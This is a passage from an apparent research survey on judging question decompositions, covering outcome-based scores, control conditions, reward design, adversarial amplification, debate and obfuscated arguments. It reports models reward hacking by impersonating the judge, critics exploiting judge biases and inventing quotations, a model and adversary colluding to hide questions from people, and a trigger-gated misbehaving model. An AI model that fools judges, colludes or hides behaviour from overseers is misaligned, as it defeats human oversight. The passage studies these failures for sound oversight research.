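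Recent work with language models suggests that judges may do better when they divide the decisions but each sees all the material. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (2026), each judge made only some of the grading decisions but saw the whole submission. On attempts to replicate research papers, the judges' agreement with expert grades was between 0.73 and 0.79, compared with about 0.60 for a single judge making all the decisions. The single judge's agreement was still lower when it had the same total budget.

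On legal documents with 22 questions each, dividing the decisions among judges helped the stronger models little or not at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.372 and 0.422 depending on how many questions each judge received, and 0.405 when it graded the document as a whole. The paper's explanation is that 22 questions were not too many for one judge. Ought's judges made only one decision at a time, so an excess of decisions is unlikely to have caused their mistakes. A trial that gave some of them the full review could measure how much of the difficulty came from missing context.

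## Measuring a split by its effect on the final answer

A critic can also test a split by answering the subquestions and checking whether this makes the right final answer more likely. This test doesn't require a definition of a good subquestion. Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues (2023) used it for questions about pictures in *Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA* because they found it hard to define ideas such as "simpler" and "logically related" precisely enough to measure.

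Let v be a picture, q a question about it, and a the correct answer. The split consists of subquestions q′₁, q′₂, … with answers a′₁, a′₂, …. It is good if

p(a | v, q) < p(a | v, q, (q′₁, a′₁), (q′₂, a′₂), …)

where p is the probability that a particular model gives to the correct answer.

In the earlier question about whether the same one of three students came first in both tests, "yes" has a probability of 1/3 and "no" 2/3 before any subanswers arrive. Suppose the proposer asks who won the first test and whether Ana won the second, and the answers are "Ben" and "no". Either Ben or Cleo won the second test, so "yes" now has a probability of 1/2. If Ben won both, the probability of the correct answer has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, and the split counts as good. If Cleo won the second, the correct answer is "no" and its probability has fallen from 2/3 to 1/2, so the same split with the same subanswers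 counts as bad.

A single case is therefore weak evidence of how good a split is. Over all nine possible pairs of winners, the probability of the correct answer increases in seven and decreases in two, and its average rises from 56% to 78%. Because the score needs many cases, it is better for judging a method of splitting questions than for judging a single split.

In practice, Khan and colleagues check only whether the model's final answer is right. They report an error correction rate, which is the share of wrong answers that splitting makes right, and an error induction rate, which is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If the model is wrong a fraction e of the time without splitting, then

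change in accuracy = e × (correction rate) − (1 − e) × (induction rate)

Counting only the errors that subquestions correct can favor the worse set of subquestions. On one set of questions that call for outside knowledge, a small vision model was wrong 50.3% of the time. Its own subquestions corrected 7.8% of its errors but turned 10.9% of its right answers wrong, lowering its accuracy by about 1.5 points. Subquestions from a much smaller text-only model corrected 10.4% of the errors but turned 53.1% of the right answers wrong, lowering accuracy by about 21 points.

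Khan and colleagues reduced the damage by splitting a question only when the vision model had little confidence in its first answer. When the model wrote its own subquestions, splitting the third of questions it was least confident about raised accuracy by 1.2 points. They chose that cut-off after seeing the results, so 1.2 points is probably a slight overestimate.

### Scores based on wording

Older measures compare a split with one a person wrote, or rate its language. Ought's 15% figure for GPT-2, on questions like the one about the frog, measured similarity to human splits. On another dataset, Ought counted correct final answers, and its system got about 30% right. That dataset had questions such as "Which school that Sir Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date?" The tasks differ too much to compare the two figures, but only the second measures how often splitting led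 to the right answer.

Different splits can be equally good because different sets of facts can determine the same answer. Someone could count a theatre's seats by adding the stalls, balcony and boxes, by adding the left and right halves, or by adding the occupied and empty seats at one performance. If splits are scored by how well they match a reference, and the first split is the reference, the other two score zero. A split that leaves out the boxes but is otherwise the same as the reference matches two of its three subquestions, yet gives the wrong total.

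Whether a subquestion shares words with the original question is no better a guide. *Text Modular Networks* (Khot, Khashabi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the question is how many years the services sector took to rebound, and the passage says that it shrank in 2002 and recovered in 2003. The system splits this into when the sector rebounded and when it started "to take a dip", then subtracts. The original question doesn't mention a dip, but the answer depends on when it began.

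Subquestions can also differ a lot in fluency with little effect on the final answers. In *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020) compared their system with an older one on questions that need facts from two Wikipedia passages. A classifier rated 60.9% of their subquestions as well formed, compared with 32.6% of the older system's, which included "Is Coldplay from which country?" Yet the final answers scored 80.1 and 79.8 respectively on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, so the answering model could evidently handle clumsy grammar.

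Perez and colleagues also tried the five splits their model ranked most likely for each question. The final score fell from 80.1 with the first choice to 79.3 at worst, compared with 77.0 without splitting. This suggests that many questions had several useful splits. But the model that gave the final answer also had the question and the passages, so it could make up for a poor split.

### A trial with questions about bridges

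To find out whether splitting helps, researchers can run the same questions with and without it and change as little else as possible. Liao and colleagues did this in a November 2026 trial with 100 questions about a US government bridge database with six tables and about 1.2 million rows. Experts wrote 20 questions at each of five difficulty levels, each with a query that gives the correct result.

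Under direct generation, a model wrote one query for the whole question. Under selective splitting, a manager model split a question only if it needed at least two distinct stages of calculation. Under forced splitting, the manager split questions by default, except for trivial lookups. When a question was split, the system wrote a query for each subquestion and combined these into a final query. All three conditions used the same database, table descriptions, prompts and procedure for repairing the final query. A query counted as correct if its result matched the experts' result, allowing a 1% difference in numbers.

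| Model | Direct | Selective (questions split) | Forced (questions split) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 85% (36) | 86% (85) |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 80% (23) | 76% (84) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 86% | 85% (10) | 85% (72) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 79% (79) | 73% (97) |

Splitting didn't raise any model's score, even though the conditions differed in ways that should have favoured it. Questions that the manager split went through extra checks, and three of the four models could pass a rejected combination to another model for a second try.

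Part of the loss came from formatting. Some combined queries returned an extra column, such as a state's code, and the strict comparison counted them as wrong. Under a more lenient comparison, GPT-4.1 scores 89% with direct generation and 87% with forced splitting, up from 83% and 76%.

For GPT-4.1-mini, forced splitting corrected five of the 14 answers that direct generation got wrong (a correction rate of 36%) and made six of its 86 right answers wrong (an induction rate of 7%). Accuracy fell by one percentage point despite the higher correction rate, because direct generation had produced about six times as many right answers as wrong ones.

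Six failures against five repairs is no evidence either way. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 7.5 points to a gain of 5.5, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. If about 11% of answers change from right to wrong or back, narrowing the margin to 2 points on either side would take roughly

0.11 × (1.96 / 0.02)² ≈ 1,056 questions

Some of the changes may also be unrelated to splitting, since a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Comparing two runs of direct generation would show how many changes to expect from chance.

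Annotators judged 96.9% of the subquestions valid, and in 76 of the 82 questions they examined, every subquestion was valid. A subquestion counted as valid if it was relevant and a logically correct step towards the answer, so a set of valid subquestions could still be missing a step. Forced splitting was also slower than direct generation, taking 20.3 seconds per question with GPT-4.1-mini compared with 6.1 seconds.

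All four models were well behind the best available in November 2026. Liao and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 62 questions about two other databases. Splitting raised strict accuracy in only one setup, where Sonnet could redo combinations for Haiku. On one database, this raised Haiku's score from 36.7% to 43.3%, a difference of two questions, but Sonnet scored 50% there without splitting.

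### Mixed results in fact-checking

In fact-checking, the same subclaims can help or hurt depending on the evidence supplied with them. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 subclaims. Splitting improved the verdicts when each subclaim came with sentences that annotators had chosen for it. When every subclaim came with all the evidence about the rumour, splitting gave no improvement and often made the verdicts worse. The annotators' choice of sentences may explain part of the gain, and giving a model the same sentences with the unsplit rumour would show how much.

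The form of the split also affects accuracy. In *The Warrant Gap* (2026), forcing every claim into six slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) lowered accuracy by up to 27.6 points compared with asking about the whole claim. Splitting each claim into as many facts as it contained lowered it by at most 7.4 points. Short claims don't have enough content for six slots, so the fixed scheme produced fragments too vague to check.

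A reasonable set of subclaims can also make the final answer worse because of the rule used to combine them. In *DecMetrics* (2025), variants of a splitting model scored 93% to 94% for completeness and about 99% for correctness, but fact-checkers did slightly worse with the splits than with whole claims. The paper attributes this to requiring the source to support every part, which can cause a true claim to be rejected over an inessential detail that is hard to verify.

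*CREDENCE* (2026) gives two incompatible descriptions of how it combines the verdicts on a claim's parts. In one, the majority verdict decides, and in the other, a single refuted part refutes the whole claim. If one part in three is refuted, the first rule accepts the claim and the second rejects it. The paper reports that splitting helped most on a set of scientific claims, but this result is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it.

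### The same split with different answerers

A good split can score badly because the answerer is weak, and a strong answerer can succeed with a bad split or none. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked every split of 1,433 questions by hand, then gave the same splits to nine models. For example, the question "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital?" was split into subquestions asking for the founding members, their capitals, and the northernmost of those capitals. The models had to answer from memory, with no documents to consult.

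On the Bamboogle question set, answering the subquestions one at a time raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy by 29.3 points, from 31.7% to 61%. With the same splits, GPT-5.1 gained 2.4 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.2. A critic who saw only these scores could conclude that the splits were excellent, nearly useless or harmful, depending on the model.

A correct split can't supply knowledge that the answerer lacks. On MuSiQue, a harder set, Mistral 7B got only 13.5% of the questions right when it answered the subquestions one at a time. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 53.9% to 46.1% in the same format, but barely changed when it saw all the subquestions together. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that strong models already work through such steps internally. The difference between the two formats suggests that the drop also occurs because an answerer who sees one subquestion at a time has less context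 for working out what it means.

Khot and colleagues avoided part of this problem by writing subquestions for a particular answerer. When they prepared training examples, they kept a candidate subquestion only if that answerer returned the expected intermediate answer. They found the expected answers by working backwards from the known final one. For the question about the services sector, they looked for two dates one year apart. But two irrelevant dates could be one year apart by coincidence, and subquestions about them would pass the same test. A critic can't use an outcome score to tell a sound split from one that reaches the right answer by accident, unless they try the split on enough cases for an unsound one to fail.

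### Control conditions

Comparing a split with no split at all isn't enough, because any extra text may change the model's answer. Khan and colleagues used several further controls with human-written subquestions about pictures. The results for their larger vision model were as follows:

| What the model received with the question and picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 79.1% |
| Subquestions and correct answers | 89.8% |
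| The same text with its words scrambled | 86.0% |
| Subquestions without answers | 84.1% |
| Subquestions with the model's own answers | 83.9% |

Scrambling the words in the subquestions removed most of the split's logic but left almost two-thirds of the gain in accuracy. Khan and colleagues point out that accuracy still fell, so the model was using more than the vocabulary. But a comparison with no split would credit the subquestions with an effect that their scrambled words mostly reproduce.

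Nonsensical subquestions can also improve answers. Khan and colleagues turned Winoground, a test of matching captions to pictures, into yes-or-no questions. The larger vision model scored 46.5%, slightly worse than guessing. When it was given subquestions from a tiny text model, many of them gibberish, its score rose to about 68.6%. Changing answers at random would have raised the score only to about 50%, so chance doesn't explain the gain. The subquestions weren't good in any ordinary sense, so their quality doesn't explain it either.

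Irrelevant subquestions are a similar control. Perez and colleagues tried them on a version of their test designed to defeat shortcuts. They got an F1 of 65.2 without splitting, 76.2 with their best splits, and 70.9 with subquestions drawn at random from a large collection. About half of the gain therefore didn't depend on choosing relevant subquestions. The random ones may not have been completely irrelevant, though, because the method replaced names in retrieved subquestions with names from the original question where it could.

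Perez and colleagues also removed parts of the input on the standard version of the test. The final model scored 76.9 when given subquestions without their answers, no better than the 77.0 it scored without splitting. It scored 80.2 when given the answers without the subquestions. The subquestions had helped by finding useful sentences in the passages, and the final model did not need them after that. Anyone interested in the reasoning behind an answer would need these controls, because the headline score does not show how the subquestions helped.

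Testing a split with a second answerer helps show whether the result depends on the first. When Perez and colleagues gave the subquestions to a much weaker model, the final score barely changed, from 80.1 to 79.9. If one split beats another with several different answerers, it is probably the better split. It also helps to supply correct subanswers. If the final answer is still wrong, the error didn't come from the answerers.

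Hiding the original material from whoever gives the final answer is also useful, because they then can't succeed by ignoring the split. A text-only model scored 63.8% on Khan and colleagues' questions about pictures. With the human subquestions and answers, it scored 81.5%, which shows that they contained much of the information it needed from the pictures.

### Using the effect as a training reward

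Roy Dipta and colleagues used several of these comparisons to train DECOMPOSERL, a 7-billion-parameter model that checks claims against a document. For each claim, the model writes eight attempts, each with a series of questions and answers and a verdict of "supported" or "refuted". Each attempt's score is the sum of seven rewards, and training makes attempts that score above their group's average more likely. A larger model judges the attempts for the last three rewards in the table. The right-hand columns show how many percentage points of accuracy the system lost when Roy Dipta and colleagues left one reward out.

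| Reward | How it works | Loss on familiar datasets | Loss on unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Share of the layout rules followed | Training collapsed | Training collapsed |
| Verdict | Whether the verdict is correct | Training collapsed | Training collapsed |
| Question count | max(0, 1 − \|n/n\* − 1\|), for n questions and n\* in a reference split | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Diversity | A penalty for questions similar to earlier ones | 0.6 | 3.2 |
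| Coverage | 1 if the judge reaches the correct verdict from the claim and the answers, without the document | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Necessity | How removing each answer changes the judge's verdict | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| Joint quality | Answerable × atomic × correctly answered, averaged over the questions | 0.7 | 2.0 |

Coverage tests sufficiency for one claim at a time. Joint quality is the product of its three parts, so a question that can't be answered from the document scores zero even if it is perfectly clear. If the model answers "I don't know", the score leaves out correctness.

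For necessity, the judge gives a verdict from all the answers and another with one answer removed. The question that produced that answer scores:

- +1 if the judge is right with the answer and wrong without it
- +½ if the judge is right either way
- 0 if the judge is wrong either way
- −1 if the judge is wrong with the answer and right without it

An attempt's score is the lowest score among its questions, so good questions can't make up for a misleading one. Suppose the model is checking the false claim that the author of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and it asks who wrote each book and whether the author won the prize. Without the answer about the prize, nothing refutes the claim, so that question should score +1. The claim can still be refuted if either one of the other two answers is removed, so those questions should score +½, which is also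 the attempt's score.

This measure is misleading when two questions both establish the decisive fact. Removing either one leaves the verdict unchanged, so each scores +½ even though the verdict depends on keeping at least one of them. The judge would have to remove answers in pairs to detect this.

DECOMPOSERL, which was trained on the effects of its questions, reached an average accuracy of 86.3% on nine datasets related to its training data and 69.8% on two others. Before this training, the same model scored 83.7% and 63.7% when asked directly for a verdict, and 83.3% and 68.5% when told to reason first. Eight earlier splitting methods that used the same base model scored between 75.2% and 81.9% on the nine related datasets, all worse than asking directly. However, any kind of training might have improved the model, so a fairer comparison would train it on the same claims to give verdicts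 without asking questions.

The losses on unfamiliar datasets are also uncertain. Most of the loss from removing the necessity reward came from one dataset, where accuracy fell from 62.5% to 53.9%. But accuracy on that dataset also fell to 54.3% when Roy Dipta and colleagues kept every reward and withheld the correct verdicts for half the training claims, yet it was 60.6% when they withheld 90%. They suggest that the two kinds of training signal interfere at intermediate levels. Each setting was run only once, so chance could account for some of both drops.

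### When nobody knows the answer

A critic can calculate an outcome score only if someone knows the correct answer, and nobody knows it for the questions where people most need help judging a model's work. People can test a way of splitting on questions with known answers, but DECOMPOSERL's results give some reason to doubt that it will work as well on the others. Removing the necessity reward lowered performance by 0.1 points on familiar datasets and 4.8 on unfamiliar ones, so someone who tested only on familiar data would have thought the reward hardly mattered.

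The model's own majority verdict can also be used in place of the correct one. Roy Dipta and colleagues trained a version with correct verdicts for only 10% of the claims. For the rest, they dropped the verdict reward, based coverage on agreement with the majority of the eight attempts, and counted a question as necessary if removing its answer changed the judge's verdict. This version scored 84.6% on familiar datasets and 69.7% on unfamiliar ones, close to the fully supervised version's scores. But if most attempts make the same mistake, this method rewards questions that lead to that mistake.

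Madhwal and colleagues instead compare a model's direct answer with the one it reaches through subquestions, and have it output "I don't know" if they differ. This detected errors better than standard measures of uncertainty. They also report that Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct direct answers matched the answers reached through subquestions more than 50 times as often as they differed from them. That ratio could be high just because the two answers usually agree. If they agreed 98% of the time, it would be 49 even if agreement had nothing to do with being right. A disagreement also doesn't show whether the fault is in the direct answer, the split or a subanswer.

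A critic could also use the answerer's confidence as a substitute for accuracy. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that confidence closely tracked accuracy across several datasets and fact-checking models, and proposed using it to choose how finely to split a claim. But in the earlier tests on questions with false premises, confidence was almost no help in finding the faulty questions. Rewarding confidence is also risky, because a proposer could earn the reward with subquestions that make a wrong answer look certain.

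## Training an adversary to find the weak part of a split

A tree of questions soon becomes too large to check completely, so a critic has to choose which parts to examine. In *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* (2019), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed training a second model, an adversary, to make that choice. He adds this adversary to iterated amplification, in which a model learns from answers that a person reached with its help.

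### Expanding the part with the lower score

Hubinger's procedure has four steps:

1. A person receives a question and either answers it or splits it into two subquestions.
2. The model answers both subquestions, and the adversary scores each answer.
3. The subquestion whose answer scored lower goes back to step 1. The model's answer to the other one stands.
4. The person combines the two answers into an answer to the question, or asks two more subquestions and returns to step 2.

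Suppose the person splits the frog question into the two volumes, and the model answers 500 cubic millimetres for the frog and 2,000 cubic micrometres for a cell. The adversary scores these answers −4 and −1, so the person works on the frog's volume, perhaps by asking for its length and average cross-section, and arrives at 50 cubic millimetres. Dividing the frog's volume by the cell's now gives 25 million cells instead of 250 million.

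Hubinger adds random noise to the scores, so the procedure sometimes expands the answer that the adversary prefers. This gives people a chance to discover that the adversary was wrong. With noise from a standard Gumbel distribution, the chance of expanding the lower-scored answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the difference between the scores. In the frog example d is 3, so the chance is about 95%.

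### What the adversary predicts

The model learns to answer a question, split it into subquestions, and combine the subanswers. For each task, the adversary has a score that predicts the negative of the model's loss. The loss measures how far the model's output is from the output it is learning to imitate, so a higher score predicts a closer match.

| Score | What the model produces | What the model learns to imitate |
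|---|---|---|
| Answer | An answer to the question | The answer that the whole procedure reaches |
| Split | Two subquestions, or a direct answer | What a person does with the same question |
| Composition | An answer based on two subanswers, or two more subquestions | What a person does with the same subanswers |

Only the score for answers determines which subquestion to expand. The scores for splits and compositions become useful in later rounds, when the model can take over splitting and composing from people wherever the adversary is confident enough in it.

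A high score for a split therefore predicts that a person would have split the question in much the same way, but the split may still be insufficient. If people forget that a frog contains blood plasma, a model that also forgets will score well, and one that adds the missing subquestion may score badly. Expanding the two volumes wouldn't expose the omission either, because both subanswers can be correct. Someone has to challenge the claim that the two volumes are enough to answer the question, as Barnes and Christiano's debate rules allow.

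More recent work also treats answers and splits separately. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, point out that rewarding a model for solving its subtasks doesn't teach it to choose the right ones. They train one model to split tasks, solve them and evaluate the results, with a separate reward for each. The reward for delegating a subtask is

R × (leaves under the subtask) / (leaves in the whole tree)

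where R is the score for the final result and a leaf is a task that nobody split further. If the final result scores 1 and three of the tree's twelve leaves are under a subtask, delegating it earns 0.25.

Lyu and colleagues intend this to discourage trivial delegation. But the reward measures how much of the work a subtask carried, so a useless split can still earn the full R. A model that passes its whole task to a single copy of itself does so, because every leaf falls under that subtask. In their experiments, the reward added little when the subtasks were nearly independent but helped when they depended on one another.

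### Searching a finished tree

The adversary could also help someone inspect an answer after training. Amplification discards its trees, but a person can have the model split the question again and follow the parts the adversary rates least trustworthy. The new tree is a reliable account of the answer only if training worked perfectly. Hubinger notes that in a tree of n questions, a perfect adversary cuts the work of finding an error from the order of n to the order of log n.

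A tree in which every question has two subquestions, down to the tenth level, contains

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023

questions. If one of the 512 leaves has a wrong answer, a perfect adversary reaches it from the root in nine choices. An adversary that is right 90% of the time at each choice, independently of the others, reaches it with probability

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

To find the leaf 90% of the time, the adversary would have to make each choice correctly about 98.8% of the time.

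The calculation also assumes that the flaw is in a leaf. Any of the tree's 511 splits could be insufficient even if every leaf is correct. A search that always moves on to one of the two subquestions would miss the bad split and end at a correct answer. The adversary also needs the option to stop at any question and challenge the split or the composition there.

### Expanding none, one or both

In a comment on the proposal, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that it always expands exactly one subquestion. If both of the model's answers are good, this wastes a person's time, and if both are bad, one of them goes uncorrected. Shah suggested randomly deciding whether to expand each subquestion separately, with a probability that depends on the adversary's score.

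Suppose a score of −4 gives a 90% chance of expansion and a score of −1 gives a 10% chance. In the frog example, people would then work on exactly one of the two volumes 82% of the time, on both 9% of the time, and on neither 9% of the time.

The amount of human work now depends on the scores. In the ten-level tree, Hubinger's procedure has people handle ten questions, one at each level. If every subquestion had a 60% chance of expansion, they would handle an average of about 26, and at 30% they would average two or three. Hubinger thought the change was probably a good idea, but expected the threshold for trusting the model to have to change during training, because the adversary performs very badly at first.

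### A debate between amplified models

The 2019 adversary learns to predict mistakes but isn't rewarded for explaining them. Hubinger's follow-up, *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020), adds that reward. Each debater is an amplified model, which is a person who can consult the model. The debaters take turns arguing about a question, and after each argument an amplified model acts as judge and decides whether the argument sufficiently answers the question. When the debate ends, the judge also decides which side's arguments were more helpful.

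The training objective combines a reward for winning the debate, the usual amplification goal of matching the amplified model's answers, and a penalty for behaviour that could be catastrophic. If every debate ends after one argument, the method is ordinary amplification, and the longer debates run, the closer it comes to pure debate.

A debater could win by pointing out that the other side's split omits something, even if most people would have split the question that way. The 2019 adversary isn't rewarded for finding such a flaw.

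Shah doubted that the combination would keep the benefits of debate. Proponents of debate base their case on honesty being the equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. They argue that a model playing against itself will reach this equilibrium. But in Hubinger's version the arguments pass through people, who aren't playing to win, so training isn't guaranteed to reach it.

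Shah illustrated this with rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Suppose a model advises a player who dislikes paper, and who plays rock instead on a third of the occasions when the model recommends paper. The model should then recommend paper half the time, scissors a third of the time and rock a sixth of the time. The player's actual moves come out even:

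- Paper: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3
- Rock: 1/6 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3
- Scissors: 1/3

The best advice compensates for the player's habit. A model might likewise learn to exaggerate the kind of evidence that the person it advises tends to overlook.

Hubinger replied that he mostly wanted the process to end as amplification, with the debate reward fading out, so he wasn't very worried if the equilibrium was slightly different. He also expected the model and the amplified model to become nearly identical by the end of training, which would restore the original equilibrium for anyone who preferred to end with debate. This answers the objection only for the end of training. The two models still differ before then, while the debate reward is supposed to be guiding the model.

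### Three ways the adversary could fail

One of three risks Hubinger named in the 2019 proposal is that the model or the adversary becomes much stronger than the other. A model far ahead of the adversary could give wrong answers that the adversary scores highly. Hubinger suggested letting each consult the other, so that an improvement in one would also help its opponent.

Another risk is that the model and the adversary cooperate. If both have goals of their own, they could make it arbitrarily unlikely that a person ever sees a certain question and corrects the answer or the score. The adversary would only have to score the model's answer to that question far above the answer to the other subquestion. By the formula for the noise, a lead of 3 points leaves a 5% chance that a person sees the question, and a lead of 10 leaves about one chance in 22,000.

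Lyu and colleagues guard against a milder version of this. Their model writes success criteria before it delegates a subtask, and later grades the result against them. If the reward for the final task trained both the criteria and the work, the grades could rise without the work improving. They therefore train the model to write criteria that rank successful attempts above failed ones, using an outside check to determine which attempts succeeded. This works only for subtasks that the outside check can judge reliably.

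The remaining risk is that even an adversary that is trying may not be able to find a flaw. For example, a model might misbehave only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. An adversary that couldn't factor the number couldn't trigger the behaviour. Hubinger left this risk and the risk of cooperation as open problems.

### Critics and weak judges

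An adversary that finds a flaw still has to convince whoever makes the decision. Several experiments in 2026 tested this with critics that judged answers rather than splits, so they are only indirect evidence about adversarial amplification.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model solve programming and logic problems. A copy of that model acted as critic, saying whether it agreed with the solution and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the baseline, the solver defended its own answer without a critic. Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, which here gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points in three of five pairings of models, and made no significant difference in the other two. One of the 14.0-point gains fell to 7.3 under a simpler prompt.

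*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a post that Elasky and colleagues rewrote in June, adds three pairings on mathematics and counts five gains in eight. The post also has results for a judge that saw only the solution, with nobody arguing for or against it:

| Task | Solver and critic / judge | Solution only | Solver defends it | Solver and critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9% | 76.6% | 90.6% |
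| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 61.5% | 77.3% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1% | 69.2% | 83.3% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9% | 77.7% | 79.1% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9% | 74.1% | 73.9% |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1% | 53.5% | 69.0% |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0% | 68.2% | 74.6% |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5% | 54.1% | 57.5% |

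In mathematics, much of the critic's apparent benefit came from undoing harm done by the solver's self-defence. When the baseline is the solution alone, the critic's gain for the larger Qwen pairing falls from 15.5 points to 4.9, and the gain for gpt-oss disappears. The three large gains on logic and code remain with either baseline.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims. An earlier version of the post gives one example where the critic helped and one where it didn't. In the first, a programming task, each request gave a number n and a total, and the solver's code rejected a request as impossible only if the total was below n. The critic pointed out that the true minimum was 2n − 1. With n = 3, the code would accept a total of 3, although the smallest possible total was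 5. The judge worked through this case and correctly rejected the code, which it had accepted without the critic.

In the other example, the critic correctly objected that the code failed for n = 0. The judge wrote a table of checks that listed a special case for n = 0 that wasn't in the code, and dismissed the objection. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict on code, it had checked the solution 82% of the time without a critic but only 31% of the time with one.

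The successful example is encouraging for training a critic of splits, because the best objection to an insufficient split is also a specific counterexample, which a judge can check without being able to solve the whole problem. In these experiments, judges did about as well with the critic's first statement alone, so later speeches contributed little.

These critics were following prompts and could agree with the solver. Training a critic to win changes its behaviour. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve maths problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. When they trained it only to solve problems, it learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. When they also trained it as a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's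 peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the correct answers supplied the reward.

However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs its objections grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues had to limit objections to between 50 and 150 words, which they acknowledge can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions didn't help, because the reward for winning overrode the instruction. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate even as the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

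In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train the critic. It learned to recognise wrong solutions quite well, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. An adversary might therefore know which part of a split is weak and still fail to convince the judge.

### Critics that judge plans

The closest research on splits with planted flaws concerns plans for using software tools. In *GNNVerifier*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) damage correct plans by giving a step the wrong tool, deleting steps, or merging several steps into one. The damaged plan must still run, so each tool has to accept the kind of input it receives. They then train a small network to score the whole plan and estimate the risk of an error at each step and each link between steps.

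Scoring the links locates a missing step at the link that skips over it. It also helps with mistakes that no single step reveals. In one example, a plan produces a poster and a chart and then sends each to the tool meant for the other. Plans that a language model corrected using the scores beat the best alternative by about 2% on measures of the steps, 9% on links and 16% on whole plans. These figures don't directly show how many planted flaws the network found.

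The method would be harder to apply to the frog question. The network can detect a gap partly because it has learned how often certain tools follow one another in correct plans, and there is no such record for an unfamiliar question. The two volumes are also parallel subquestions, so the missing one doesn't leave a gap between consecutive steps. And a flaw planted at random may be easier to spot than one a proposer chose in order to deceive.

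*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) tested critics on errors already in plans for household tasks. The best model, o4-mini, flagged 80% of the needless or missing actions, and 93% of its objections were correct. That is a good result, but people and models know far more about what making coffee involves than about what determines the number of cells in a frog. The 80% figure also combines needless actions with missing ones, which are usually harder to notice.

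Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train a model to score the parts of a split directly. They used a form of debate from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025). One side splits a claim into subclaims, the other gives each subclaim a probability, and the first side chooses which subclaim to pursue. The claims were answers to questions about long passages. The scoring model's accuracy stayed at around 60% throughout training, and in a sample debate its probabilities were all close to 50%.

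The subclaims in the splits had little to do with the claim above them, so the scoring model had little to learn from. Guan and Hou used models with only 1 to 8 billion parameters, and a larger model might do much better. They did not build a set of splits with hidden flaws, and recommend doing so only once the scoring model can learn from honest splits.

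## Splits whose flaw the critic cannot locate

Some splits contain a false part that neither side can locate, even though both know it is there. Barnes and Christiano described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, and a split with this problem is an *obfuscated split*. An adversary that searches a tree by following the weaker branch can't find the false part, because it can't tell which branch is weaker.

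### A factor that nobody can find

Their simplest example is the question of whether RSA-2048, the 617-digit number from the factoring challenge, has any prime factors smaller than itself. It does, and a computer can establish this quickly without finding one. If n is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2^(n−1) by n always leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 15, the power is 16,384 and the remainder is 4, so 15 isn't prime. The calculation doesn't reveal that the factors are 3 and 5.

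A dishonest debater who wants to defend the answer "no" can pick some number X and make two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor from X upwards, apart from itself.

This split is sufficient, since the answer would be "no" if both claims were true. At least one of them is false, but if X is about the size of the factors, the honest debater can't say which. Anyone who could judge the first claim for every X could factor the number by repeatedly halving the search range. The smaller factor has at most 1,024 binary digits, so about 1,024 judgements would be enough.

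The honest debater also argues in two steps, that a certain lemma is true and that it implies the test for composite numbers is always right. The dishonest debater can reply that one of these steps must be wrong, without saying which. Each debater then insists that the other's argument contains an error but can't find it. A judge who checks a few steps of each argument will never find an error in the honest one and will almost never find one in the dishonest one.

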